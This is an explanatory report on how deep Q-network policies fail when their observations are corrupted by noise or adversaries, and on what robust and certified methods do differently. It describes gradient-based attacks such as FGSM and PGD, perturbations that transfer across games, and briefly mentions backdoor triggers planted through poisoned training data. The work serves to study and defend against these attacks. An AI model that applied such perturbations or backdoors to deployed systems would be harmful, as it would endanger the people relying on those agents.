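# Deep Q-networks trained on clean observations and run on corrupted ones: how nominal policies fail and what robust policies do differently

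## Training on clean observations, running on corrupted ones

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward in an environment. One of its standard tools is the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes in a description of the current situation and estimates, for each available action, the total reward to come if the agent takes that action now. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method and tested it on seven Atari video games, with screen images as the input.

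A DQN usually learns from exact observations in a game emulator or simulator. Its designers then freeze it and deploy it, and its input may then come from a noisy camera, a GPS receiver that is off by two metres, or a tampered data channel. The environment behaves as it did in training, but the network receives incorrect observations. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists altered observations among the most heavily studied attacks on such systems, and research on them continues, for example in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026).

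In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) explicitly describe an agent that trains a DQN on clean observations and receives only corrupted ones during execution. Their method, CARRL, keeps the trained network as it is but changes the rule that picks the action.

### What a deep Q-network learns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The agent then receives a reward $r$ and the environment moves to a next state $s'$, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. In the simulator that Lütjens and colleagues used, a robot vehicle shares a space with one other moving agent, which represents a pedestrian. The network's input lists the position, velocity and radius of both, plus the robot's goal. The robot moves at a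 constant 1 metre per second, and its eleven actions are heading changes between 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision.

In practice, the "true state" is the exact input the network would have received without corruption. This input doesn't fully describe the environment. The robot has no access to the other agent's intentions, and an Atari screen doesn't show everything in the emulator's memory. A single screen doesn't even show which way a ball is moving, which is why Mnih and colleagues gave their network the last four frames stacked together.

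The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts as $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action. The optimal Q-function $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

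$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

The optimal value $Q^*$ of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. An agent that knows $Q^*$ needs no further planning. It looks up the values for its current state and takes the action with the highest one. This policy is optimal only if the agent looks up the values for its true state.

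For a small problem one could store $Q^*$ as a table and apply the equation over and over until the entries settle. Atari screens are far too numerous for that, so a DQN approximates the table with a network $Q(s,a;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Training takes a recorded step $(s,a,r,s')$, computes a target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

and nudges the weights so as to reduce the squared error $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$. Suppose the step paid nothing, the network's best value at the next state is 0.8, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The target is then 0.72, and if the network currently gives 0.5 for the action taken, the update pushes that output upward. The target is "bootstrapped", meaning that it rests partly on the network's own estimate rather than on an observed return. Only at the end of an episode does the target consist of the reward alone.

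Without further changes, this procedure is prone to instability. Successive steps of a game are very similar, so the network would learn from long runs of near-duplicates. Mnih and colleagues therefore kept the most recent million frames in a replay buffer and trained on random batches of 32 drawn from it. Every change to the weights would also shift the targets, so DQN computes the targets with an older copy of the weights, the $\theta^-$ above, which stays fixed between updates. This copy is called the target network, and Lütjens and colleagues give an update interval of 10,000 for theirs.

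The agent also has to try actions that do not yet look good. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, it takes a random action with probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise. Mnih and colleagues lowered this probability from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. The literature also uses ε for the perturbation budget, which is how far an input may be off when the agent runs after training. In the experiments of Lütjens and colleagues, the exploration rate ends near 0.055, while the robustness parameter ε takes values such as 0.1.

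### What "offline" means

Lütjens and colleagues call training "offline", meaning before deployment, and execution "online". During training, the agent can act in the simulator without limit, so it can try a bad action, observe the result and try again.

Offline reinforcement learning is a different problem. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning from a dataset that another policy collected once, with no interaction with the environment during training. A hospital's treatment records are a typical case. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this is difficult because the log does not contain the consequences of actions nobody took, and the learner cannot try them. Much of the field's work therefore aims to stop networks from overvaluing actions that the data do not cover, and the chapter on offline learning in the textbook *Deep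 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is largely about such methods.

The terms "online" and "off-policy" add to the confusion. Levine and colleagues call a learner online if it keeps collecting new experience with its latest policy, so they use the word for a way of training. Lütjens and colleagues use it for execution, when a finished network runs without learning. A DQN gathers its own experience, but it is "off-policy" because it learns the value of the greedy policy while following a more exploratory one, and because its replay buffer holds steps from many older versions of itself.

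A Q-network trained from a fixed log and then run on a faulty sensor has two sources of error, gaps in the log and corruption of the input, and an experiment would have trouble telling them apart. The first source is much smaller for a DQN that trained freely on exact observations. Lütjens and colleagues go further and assume that training has converged to $Q^*$, which leaves the corrupted input as the only source of error, though no real network fully meets that assumption.

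### One step of execution

After training, the weights no longer change. The nominal policy is the rule that takes the action with the highest Q-value at the observation received, as if that observation were the true state. One step goes like this:

1. The environment is in the true state $s$.
2. Noise or an adversary turns $s$ into a corrupted observation $o$, and the agent receives only $o$.
3. The network computes $Q(o,a)$ for every action, and the agent takes $\arg\max_a Q(o,a)$, the action with the highest value.
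4. The environment pays the reward for taking that action in $s$, and moves to a next state from $s$.

The harm occurs in the last step. Suppose a pedestrian stands straight ahead of the robot, but the corrupted observation $o$ places the pedestrian well to the left. Driving straight gets the highest Q-value, which is correct for the scene described in $o$, but the pedestrian is actually in the robot's path. In the notation of *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the policy acts on $\nu(s)$, the adversary's version of the state, while the environment still transitions from $s$.

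The next step starts from the state that the wrong action produced, with a new observation and a new corruption. The earlier corrupted observation is usually no longer in the input, but the effects of the wrong action remain in the state. An exception is a network that stacks four frames, if each frame is corrupted separately, because earlier corrupted frames then remain in the input. Since the weights are frozen, the network does not learn from repeated collisions.

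Corrupting observations is different from attacking the environment itself. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the literature into attacks that alter what the agent observes and attacks that alter the transitions, for instance by applying disturbing forces to a robot. Under the second kind, the agent's observations may still be accurate even though the transitions have changed. In the setting considered here, the transitions are the same as in training and only the observations are corrupted.

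An older model of imperfect observations, the partially observed Markov decision process, gives each state a fixed probability distribution over observations. It describes ordinary sensor noise well. Zhang and colleagues argue that it does not describe an adversary well, because fixed probabilities cannot express a worst case. The most harmful observation depends on the policy acting on it.

### How far an observation may stray

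If an adversary could replace the observation with anything, the observation would be useless to any policy. Analyses therefore limit the corruption to a perturbation set $B(s)$, which contains every observation it may produce from the true state $s$. This set is usually a ball around $s$ whose radius is the budget ε.

The shape of the ball depends on the norm used to measure distance. If a pedestrian's position has two coordinates and the budget is 0.2 metres, the $\ell_\infty$ norm (the max norm) allows each coordinate to be off by up to 0.2 independently. The ball is therefore a square, and it includes an error of 0.2 in both coordinates. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, so its ball is a disc. The disc excludes that corner but includes an error of 0.15 in one coordinate and 0.1 in the other, a distance of about 0.18. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the two absolute errors,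 which is 0.25 for this second point, so its ball excludes both points. Most work on images uses the max norm.

For images, the perturbation budget can be a single number, since every pixel has the same scale. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a natural reference point. An 8-bit image discards differences below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should ignore any change smaller than that. A robot's inputs mix distances, angles and torques, which have different scales, so *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) gives each input its own budget and sets it to zero for quantities the agent knows exactly.

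If the observation $o$ lies within ε of the true state $s$, then $s$ also lies within ε of $o$. An agent that knows the budget ε therefore knows that the true state is somewhere in a ball of radius ε around what it observed. But the agent may not know the budget. Everett and colleagues distinguish the budget the adversary uses from the one the agent assumes, and their guarantees hold only when the assumed ball contains the real one.

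### Noise and adversaries

Uniform noise shifts each input by a random amount, with every value between $-\sigma$ and $+\sigma$ equally likely, so the corrupted observation stays within a max-norm ball of radius $\sigma$ around the clean one.

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no finite ball contains all of it. Everett and colleagues suggest a budget of two standard deviations, which covers about 95 per cent of the readings of a single quantity. In a 100-step episode, about five readings of that quantity would still fall outside the ball.

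An adversary searches the perturbation set for a harmful observation. Lütjens and colleagues define the worst observation as any that makes the nominal policy take the action with the lowest Q-value at the true state. Such an observation may not exist within the budget, and finding it exactly can take a lot of computation, so in practice attackers approximate. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for image classifiers, computes how a loss changes with each input and moves every input by the full ε in the more harmful direction. Against a DQN, the loss can measure how far the network is from preferring the worst action, and the attack steps in the direction that lowers it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with smaller steps, moving the result back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to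 Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that PGD on image classifiers reached much the same loss from many random starting points, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

These attacks require the network's weights. An attacker without them can build a perturbation against a different network, which may also work on the target, or train a second agent whose actions are the perturbations, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes.

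Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear function to explain why a chosen perturbation is so much worse than a random one of the same size. Suppose the function has $n$ inputs, its weights have average size $m$, and each input changes by $\varepsilon$. If every change matches the sign of its weight, the effects add up and the output moves by $\varepsilon m n$. If the signs are random, the effects mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the output typically moves by only about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The chosen perturbation is therefore about $\sqrt{n}$ times as effective, which is 168 times for an Atari DQN with 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 inputs, but only 1.4 times for a robot with two corrupted position coordinates. Real networks are only roughly linear, so these figures are a guide at best, but they suggest that tests with random noise are poor evidence of how a policy will handle an adversary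 when the input is an image, and better evidence when it is a handful of sensor readings.

### Drop, gain and cost

A policy's clean return is the total reward it earns with exact observations, and its corrupted return is what it earns with corrupted ones. A robust policy is one chosen or trained to do well under corruption within a stated perturbation set. Comparing it with the nominal policy involves four numbers, here invented:

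| Policy | Clean return | Corrupted return |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100 | 40 |
| Robust | 90 | 85 |

The nominal policy's return drops by 60, from 100 on clean observations to 40 on corrupted ones. The robust policy's return on corrupted observations is 85, a gain of 45 over the nominal policy. On clean observations its return is 90, which is 10 less than the nominal policy's.

These quantities are easy to confuse. Under corruption, the robust policy earns 45 more than the nominal policy. Subtracting the robust policy's drop from the nominal policy's gives 60 − 5 = 55, which overstates the benefit because the robust policy started 10 lower. A policy that earns 30 with or without corruption has no drop, but it is still worse than the nominal policy in both columns.

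The robust policy gains 45 when observations are corrupted and loses 10 when they are clean. If each episode is either wholly clean or wholly corrupted, it does better on average once more than 10 in 55 episodes, or about 18 per cent, are corrupted.

Each corrupted return also depends on the perturbation budget and the attack used. FGSM and PGD only approximate the worst observation, so the return measured with either may be higher than the worst-case return. The attack has to target the policy being tested. Perturbations computed against the nominal network may have little effect on a robust one, and reusing them would make the robust policy's gain look larger than it is.

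## Two ways a corrupted observation misleads a Q-network

A corrupted observation can lead to a bad action even when the Q-network is accurate. In a wrong-state error, the observation matches a state a robot could be in, and the network's Q-values for that state are correct, but the robot is in a different state. For example, the robot might receive a false position for a pedestrian in its path and choose an action that would be right only if the pedestrian were there.

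In other cases, known as off-distribution error, the network's values are themselves wrong. A person wouldn't notice if every pixel of an Atari DQN's input changed by at most one grey level out of 255, up in some places and down in others. But Atari games don't produce such patterns, so training never fitted the network's output for them.

Both labels are specific to this report. Sun and Zheng (2024) make a similar distinction in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. They count an observation as valid if the game can reach it from a starting state under some policy. They argue that bounded noise on each pixel mostly produces invalid observations in Atari games. In a continuous gridworld where an agent looks for gold and must avoid a bomb, most perturbed observations are still valid but often describe a different situation from the one the agent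 is in.

### Why training leaves unfamiliar inputs open

A DQN learns values only from inputs the agent has encountered. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the loss as an average over the steps in the replay buffer. The target also uses the network's output at the next state, which the agent visited too. An Atari input has 28,224 pixel values with 256 possible levels each, so the number of possible inputs has about 68,000 digits, while the buffer of Mnih and colleagues held a million frames. The network must generalise to screens that resemble the stored ones to play at all, but two networks can fit the same buffer equally well and still give very different values for the same noisy screen.

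More exploration doesn't close this gap. A random action in epsilon-greedy exploration may take the agent to a state it would otherwise have missed, but the emulator still renders that state without corruption.

The network's outputs also don't show whether an input is unfamiliar. The network produces one estimate of future reward per action for any input, even pure static. The nominal policy takes the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose five actions are equally good, and the network's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the five estimates will be about 1.16 too high on average.

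Such overestimates occur in practice. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) built a copy of the Atari game Amidar, in which the player walks along a grid, earns points for each new line segment and avoids five enemies. The copy let them remove or move enemies, fill in segments beforehand, or start the player somewhere new. They compared the value a trained DQN gave a state with the reward the agent went on to collect. The errors were small and centred on zero in ordinary play, but the network always overestimated in states the agent did not normally visit and in states the original game could never produce.

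The agent scored worst in the conditions with the largest overestimates. With a single segment filled in, its reward fell by an order of magnitude, although it was slightly closer to finishing the level. After some of the other changes, it mostly stood still. Witty and colleagues also found that the agent did worst in states where the activations in the network's last hidden layer were furthest from those of the training data.

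Part of the measured overestimate comes from the agent's bad play, which lowers the reward it collects. The experiment also changed the game, not the agent's view of it, so every screen was accurate. That rules out wrong-state error and makes this a fairly clean measurement of how Q-values behave on unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't establish that pixel noise also raises Q-values. Most studies of pixel noise report scores or chosen actions, not Q-values.

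### Which part a better network could fix

Many corruptions cause both errors at once. Let $\hat{s}$ be the valid state that the observation $o$ most resembles. The error in the value of an action then splits into two parts:

$$Q(o,a) - Q^*(s,a) = \big[\,Q(o,a) - Q^*(\hat{s},a)\,\big] + \big[\,Q^*(\hat{s},a) - Q^*(s,a)\,\big]$$

The left bracket is off-distribution error plus any error the network already makes on clean inputs, and the right bracket is wrong-state error. If the corruption only moves a pedestrian's coordinates, $o$ is itself a valid state, so the left bracket is close to zero for a well-trained network. The right bracket is zero if the corruption only adds faint pixel noise, because $\hat{s}$ is then the true state. The split is not always unique, because an observation may resemble two valid states equally well.

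The two errors can have opposite signs. Suppose moving up is worth 0.6 in the true state and 0.3 in the state the observation resembles, and the network outputs 0.7. The off-distribution error is +0.4 and the wrong-state error is −0.3, for a total of +0.1. Removing the noise from the image would lower the output to 0.3, which is further from the true value of 0.6.

A better-fitted function could in principle remove the off-distribution part of the error. If only one true state could have produced an observation, the right Q-values for that observation are those of that state. A function that assigns them may be hard to find, but it exists because the observation determines the state.

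No policy can always choose the right action from the observation alone when two true states need different actions but yield the same observation. Suppose a pedestrian stands 0.2 metres to the left of the robot's path in one state and 0.2 metres to the right in another, and corruption can shift the observed position by up to 0.2 metres. Both states can then produce a reading of "straight ahead". The robot should steer right in the first state and left in the second, but a policy that receives only this reading must respond to both in the same way. A larger network or longer training would not change that. The policy can still choose the response that works best overall, as policies that expect corruption try to do.

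Two states can share an observation only if they are at most 2ε apart, so how often this happens depends on the budget. With a budget of 1/255 in the max norm, the two screens must differ by at most two grey levels at every pixel. Two Pong screens with the ball in clearly different places differ by much more than that at the ball's pixels, so the corrupted screen still shows where the ball is. Yet in Sun and Zheng's tests, a PGD attack with this budget reduced a DQN's Pong score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. Nearly all of that loss must be off-distribution error.

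Another of their experiments supports this. They trained a diffusion model, which removes noise from images step by step, on clean game frames and used it to clean the input to an ordinary DQN. Under a stronger attack with a budget of 15/255, the DQN scored −21 without the cleaning and 18.8 with it. Its weights were the same in both cases, so it had already learned good values for the true scene. An attacker who designs the perturbation to survive the cleaning might do more damage.

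Recovery was less complete in the gridworld. The DQN scored 156.5 there on clean observations and −53 under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.5. A second network that estimated the true state from past observations and actions raised the score only to 45.7. This is consistent with the corruption having destroyed information, but the evidence is weak because the average covers ten episodes with a standard deviation of 134, and the estimator was a different kind of model from the one used in Pong.

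### Sorting common corruptions

A Pong ball drawn a few pixels lower causes wrong-state error. The game could have produced that screen, so the network may choose the correct action for the screen it receives and still send the paddle to the wrong place. This holds only if the ball is shifted by the same amount in all four stacked frames and doesn't end up inside a wall. The shift is also large in the max norm, because a few pixels change from background to ball, so the usual tests with small pixel budgets exclude it.

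Shifting the whole picture, unlike moving the ball, causes mostly off-distribution error, even though both changes are simple and regular. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, shifted every Pong frame by two pixels in one direction and one in the other, and the agent's score fell to −21. A person would play on as before, because the ball and the paddle keep their relative positions. But the game always draws its walls and scores in the same place, and the network had never been given frames with them anywhere else.

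Gaussian noise on pixels is also off-distribution, since game frames don't contain speckle, but it does little harm at low strength. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, measured the loss on a scale where 0 is the clean score and 1 is the score of an agent that always takes the worst action. Weak Gaussian noise reduced performance by between 0.03 and 0.08 on this scale in six Atari games. An input can therefore lie outside the training data without changing the Q-values much. Noise strong enough to hide the ball also causes wrong-state error, because different true states start to look alike. Gaussian noise on a robot's position reading causes wrong-state error even at low strength, because the shifted coordinates are as plausible as the true ones.

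Recoloured bricks in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out a wall of bricks, are a clear example of off-distribution error. Every brick is still visible in its place, and the best action is the same. The only exception would be a new colour with the same grey level as the background. The bricks would then vanish from the DQN's greyscale input, and the screen would resemble a later stage of the game.

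One bad frame in a stack of four can mislead the network in both ways. If the camera repeats an old image, for example, the frame may be valid on its own, but the four frames together may show a ball that jumps backwards and then forwards again. No real game contains that motion, so the stack is off-distribution. The network also uses the stack to work out the ball's direction, so it may output values close to the correct ones for a ball moving the other way. If each decision adds one new frame, the bad frame remains in the input for four decisions.

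A constant sensor bias, such as a GPS receiver that always reads two metres too far east, causes wrong-state error in most places. Each reading is plausible, and the distances between successive readings still match the robot's speed, so checking earlier readings would not expose the bias. But a reading that places the robot inside a wall describes an impossible state. If every position in the input shifts by the same amount, including the goal and the pedestrian, the best action may not change.

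A change in brightness is the image equivalent of a constant bias, and it is off-distribution. In one comparison by Korkmaz, adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel had a negligible effect on an ordinarily trained policy. In Pong, multiplying every pixel by 1.7 and adding 40 lowered the score to −21.

### Which input features the network relies on

Off-distribution error also depends on which part of the input changes. Beylier, Selder and colleagues studied this in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) using saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a network's output. They added up the contributions for each object on the screen and called the resulting shares "attention". They compared DQN and QR-DQN, a variant that predicts the whole distribution of returns, with A2C and PPO, two methods that learn action probabilities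 directly.

In Breakout, all four methods at first shifted attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle. By the end of training, DQN and QR-DQN had about 60 per cent of their attention on the bricks, and A2C and PPO had about 20 per cent. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover about as many pixels as the bricks, had no measurable effect on any of the four.

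The recolouring test matters because saliency maps alone are weak evidence. Different methods can produce different maps, and researchers seldom test their interpretations experimentally. Here, three other saliency methods gave the same result about the bricks, and the agents' behaviour was consistent with it. Lower skill doesn't explain the failure. DQN reached only about 200 points in training, but QR-DQN reached about 400, like A2C and PPO, and was just as fragile as DQN. Beylier and colleagues attribute part of the difference to replay buffers, but the methods also differed in other training settings, and the recolouring test covered only one game.

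Adversarial perturbations show that the network also relies on patterns people cannot see. In her 2021 experiments, Korkmaz computed a small perturbation that pushed the network towards a different action on one random screen, then added it to every screen of another episode. This reduced performance by between 0.52 and 1.0 on her scale across the six games. Adding perturbations from one game to another reduced performance by between 0.31 in Time Pilot and 0.99 in Crazy Climber. Perturbations computed by a second method transferred well to Pong and Road Runner, but had almost no effect in three of the six games.

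A pattern computed in one game doesn't depict anything in another, so wrong-state error is an unlikely explanation. The damage was still systematic. In Crazy Climber, 71 per cent of the changed choices went to the same action, which left the agent stuck. Korkmaz concludes that the networks learn "non-robust features", patterns that help predict good actions during training but can be switched on or off by tiny changes. A later paper, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), interprets the shared directions as a sign that the networks are approximately linear, which fits Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many small changes add up.

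On this account, a Q-network's values at a perturbed screen come from correlations it learned in training. The perturbation triggers a pattern that the network associates with a particular situation, even though that situation is absent. To avoid the error, the network would have to stop relying on such patterns, but the ordinary training loss doesn't penalize them because they help on clean screens.

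### Changed dynamics and corrupted training data

Two other problems are also called robustness problems. In a robust Markov decision process, the transitions may differ from those in training, within stated limits, and the aim is to find a policy that does well under the worst transitions allowed. In data poisoning, someone alters the training data, so the network learns the wrong values.

| Problem | Observation during execution | Q-values at the true state |
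|---|---|---|
| Corrupted observations | Inaccurate | As good as training made them |
| Changed dynamics | Accurate | Out of date, because they assume the old transitions |
| Poisoned training data | Accurate | Wrong since training |

A corrupted observation changes the state an agent observes without changing its true state. This is easy to confuse with a robust decision process, where a small perturbation may change the true state. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023), for example, perturbs the next state by changing the size of the step that leads there. If a robot at position 2.0 would normally move to 3.0, a 10 per cent perturbation of that step takes it to 3.1, and its sensors correctly report 3.1. Under a corrupted observation, the sensors may also report 3.1, but the robot is at 3.0.

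A policy trained to handle slippery floors or gusts of wind may keep a greater distance from obstacles, which could help when a position reading is slightly off. But Everett and colleagues point out that policies trained for worst-case randomness in the environment could still fail on carefully constructed observations. They also mention a case on the boundary between environmental disturbances and corrupted observations, in which an agent that could push its opponent learned to distract it visually instead. The opponent's observations were accurate but still led it to act badly.

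*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) makes this separation systematic by listing five things that can change: the starting states, the way states produce observations, the way the agent carries out its policy, the transitions and the rewards. Across published benchmarks and the paper's own experiments, no method did best under every change, so success against altered transitions is poor evidence of robustness to altered observations. The paper's terminology differs in that "out-of-distribution" means any difference between training and deployment conditions, which would include a shifted pedestrian whose reported position looks normal.

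A simple way to tell corrupted inputs from poisoned training is to give the agent exact observations. If corrupted observations are the only problem, the agent returns to its clean performance as soon as the corruption stops, because the corruption did not change its weights. A poisoned agent may keep choosing bad actions. Backdoor attacks combine poisoned training with corrupted inputs. The attacker alters the training data so that the network behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in its input. Such an agent can pass every test on exact observations, and the trigger may be a small change to a few pixels.

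## When the chosen action changes and what the change costs

Wrong Q-values harm a nominal policy only if they change its action. If a corrupted screen lowers every Q-value by 5, the actions keep their order and the agent behaves as before. If it lowers the best action's value by 0.02 and raises that of an action with nearly the same value by 0.02, the agent may act differently. An action flip is a step at which the agent chooses a different action than it would have chosen if it had observed the true state. The number of flips is a poor measure of the damage, because a flip can be harmless or lose the game.

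### When an action survives corruption

Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest Q-value at the true state $s$, and let $b$ be any other action. The lead of $a^*$ over $b$ at an observation $o$ is

$$\Delta_b(o) = Q(o,a^*) - Q(o,b)$$

At the true state every lead is positive, unless two actions tie. The smallest of these leads is the action gap, the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-value. The agent still takes $a^*$ at $o$ if all the leads are positive there too. Ties aside, the action therefore survives every allowed corruption exactly when

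$$\min_{o \in B(s)} \Delta_b(o) > 0 \quad \text{for every } b \neq a^*$$

Observation errors can make the agent switch to an action other than the runner-up at the true state. Suppose a robot's Q-values are 0.80 for driving straight, 0.78 for turning left and 0.70 for turning right. Small errors in a pedestrian's observed position might shift the first two values together, so that left never overtakes straight. The same errors might raise the value of turning right to 0.85, above the other two. A test that compares the best action only with the runner-up would miss this change.

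A simpler condition uses only the action gap: if the corruption changes each Q-value by less than half the gap, the best action keeps the highest value. With a gap of 0.02, each value must change by less than 0.01. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, gives this rule for an estimated Q-function with two actions. It also applies to corrupted observations because the values at $o$ can be treated as estimates of the values at $s$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With the same gap of 0.02, lowering every value by 5 violates the condition but doesn't change the action.

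A flip can also be harmless or even helpful. The network may already rank the wrong action highest at the true state, and the corruption may happen to switch it to a better one. A flip can't help if the network has learned $Q^*$ exactly, because no action is then better than the one it takes on clean observations.

### How far a small budget can move the lead

Nobody can check every observation in the perturbation set of an Atari screen one by one. For small changes, a linear approximation gives a good first estimate. If the corruption adds $\delta_i$ to input $i$, then

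$$\Delta_b(s+\delta) \approx \Delta_b(s) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial \Delta_b}{\partial s_i}$$

Under a max-norm budget $\varepsilon$, the lead falls fastest if the attacker applies the fast gradient sign method to it. The total fall is the budget times the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient difference:

$$\varepsilon \,\big\lVert \nabla_s Q(s,a^*) - \nabla_s Q(s,b) \big\rVert_1$$

The approximation predicts a flip if this amount is greater than the lead over some rival.

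Corruption can change the order of two Q-values only through the difference between their gradients. Both values can be very sensitive to the input, but if they rise and fall by the same amount, their order stays the same.

An Atari DQN has 28,224 inputs, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If each derivative of the lead had a size of 0.001, an illustrative value, turning one pixel from black to white would change the lead by only 0.001. But the sizes add up to 28.2, so a budget of 1/255, or one grey level per input, could reduce the lead by 28.2/255, or about 0.11. That is more than enough to erase a lead of 0.05. An adversary could do that with a budget of only 0.05/28.2, or about 0.0018, which is less than half a grey level.

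An action that passes the linear test may still change, because a typical DQN is linear only in small patches of its input space and the gradient may be steeper a short distance away.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, turn the question round and look for the largest perturbation size at which no change to the observation can alter the action. They can prove a lower bound on this size for a smoothed version of the network. The smoothed value $\tilde Q(s,a)$ is the average of the network's outputs over many copies of the observation, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added. Averaging limits how steeply the values can change. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two highest-valued actions, and the outputs lie between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, the action cannot flip within a straight-line ($\ell_2$) distance of

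$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q(s,a_1)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q(s,a_2)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)\right]$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If the outputs run from 0 to 1, the top two smoothed values are 0.55 and 0.45, and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the radius is about 0.013. Changing every pixel of an Atari input by one grey level covers a straight-line distance of 168/255, or 0.66, so this certificate would fall far short of the usual max-norm budget. A larger $\sigma$ doesn't necessarily increase the radius. It makes the values change more slowly, but it also shrinks the best action's lead because the averages include more heavily corrupted screens.

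In Pong, Wu and colleagues found that some states allow a larger certified radius than others, and that these states recur periodically. The ball's regular trips across the screen are a likely cause. The radius alone does not measure how much reward the agent would lose if its chosen action changed.

### Noise against an adversary

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about random signs also applies to the lead. If each pixel goes up or down by one grey level with equal probability, the lead shifts by a random amount with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ times the $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient difference. The table compares this standard deviation with the worst-case shift, again with a derivative of 0.001 for each input and a budget of 1/255.

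| Number of inputs | Worst-case shift of the lead | Standard deviation under random noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28,224 | 0.11 | 0.00066 | 168 |
| 4 | 0.000016 | 0.0000078 | 2 |

On the Atari input, a lead of 0.05 equals about 76 standard deviations of this noise, so a change in the chosen action is practically impossible. For a typical shift to reach 0.05, each pixel would have to change by 76 grey levels. Noise that strong makes the linear approximation unreliable and may also hide the ball.

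With four inputs, random noise has a 1 in 16 chance at each step of matching the signs an adversary would choose, so it matches them about six times in a 100-step episode. With 28,224 inputs, the chance is 1 in $2^{28224}$.

The factor of 168 is an upper limit for an input of this size. The ratio is the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient difference divided by its $\ell_2$ norm, and it reaches $\sqrt{n}$ only if all $n$ derivatives have the same magnitude. If a lead depended equally on only 100 pixels around the ball, the ratio would be 10. An adversary therefore has less of an advantage over noise when the lead depends mainly on a few relevant pixels.

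Image classifiers follow a similar rule. In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved that for a linear classifier with $d$ inputs, the distance to a different label in a random direction is roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times the shortest straight-line distance, though the exact factor varies a good deal from one random direction to another. The earlier *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a linear example with 2,500 inputs in which robustness to random noise is at least 15 times the adversarial robustness. This guaranteed minimum is well below the typical factor of roughly $\sqrt{2500} = 50$.

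For nonlinear classifiers, the proof requires the boundary between labels to be nearly flat, and flatter still as the number of inputs grows. Fawzi and colleagues found that several image networks closely matched their estimates. A greedy DQN is also a classifier, with actions as its labels, so the proof applies wherever its boundaries are flat enough, though Fawzi and colleagues did not test one.

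In the same analysis, an attacker who can combine only $m$ randomly chosen directions in the input space needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as an unrestricted attacker does. For an Atari input, with $d = 28{,}224$, this factor is 168 for one direction and 10 for 282. An attacker who controls 1 per cent of the directions is therefore much closer to a full adversary than to random noise.

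### Why action gaps are often small

In most states, an agent can repair one poor action on the next step. In Pong, for example, an agent that moves its paddle the wrong way while the ball is on the far side of the screen has plenty of time to move it back. $Q^*$ reflects this because its value for a poor action is the expected return from taking that action once and playing optimally from then on.

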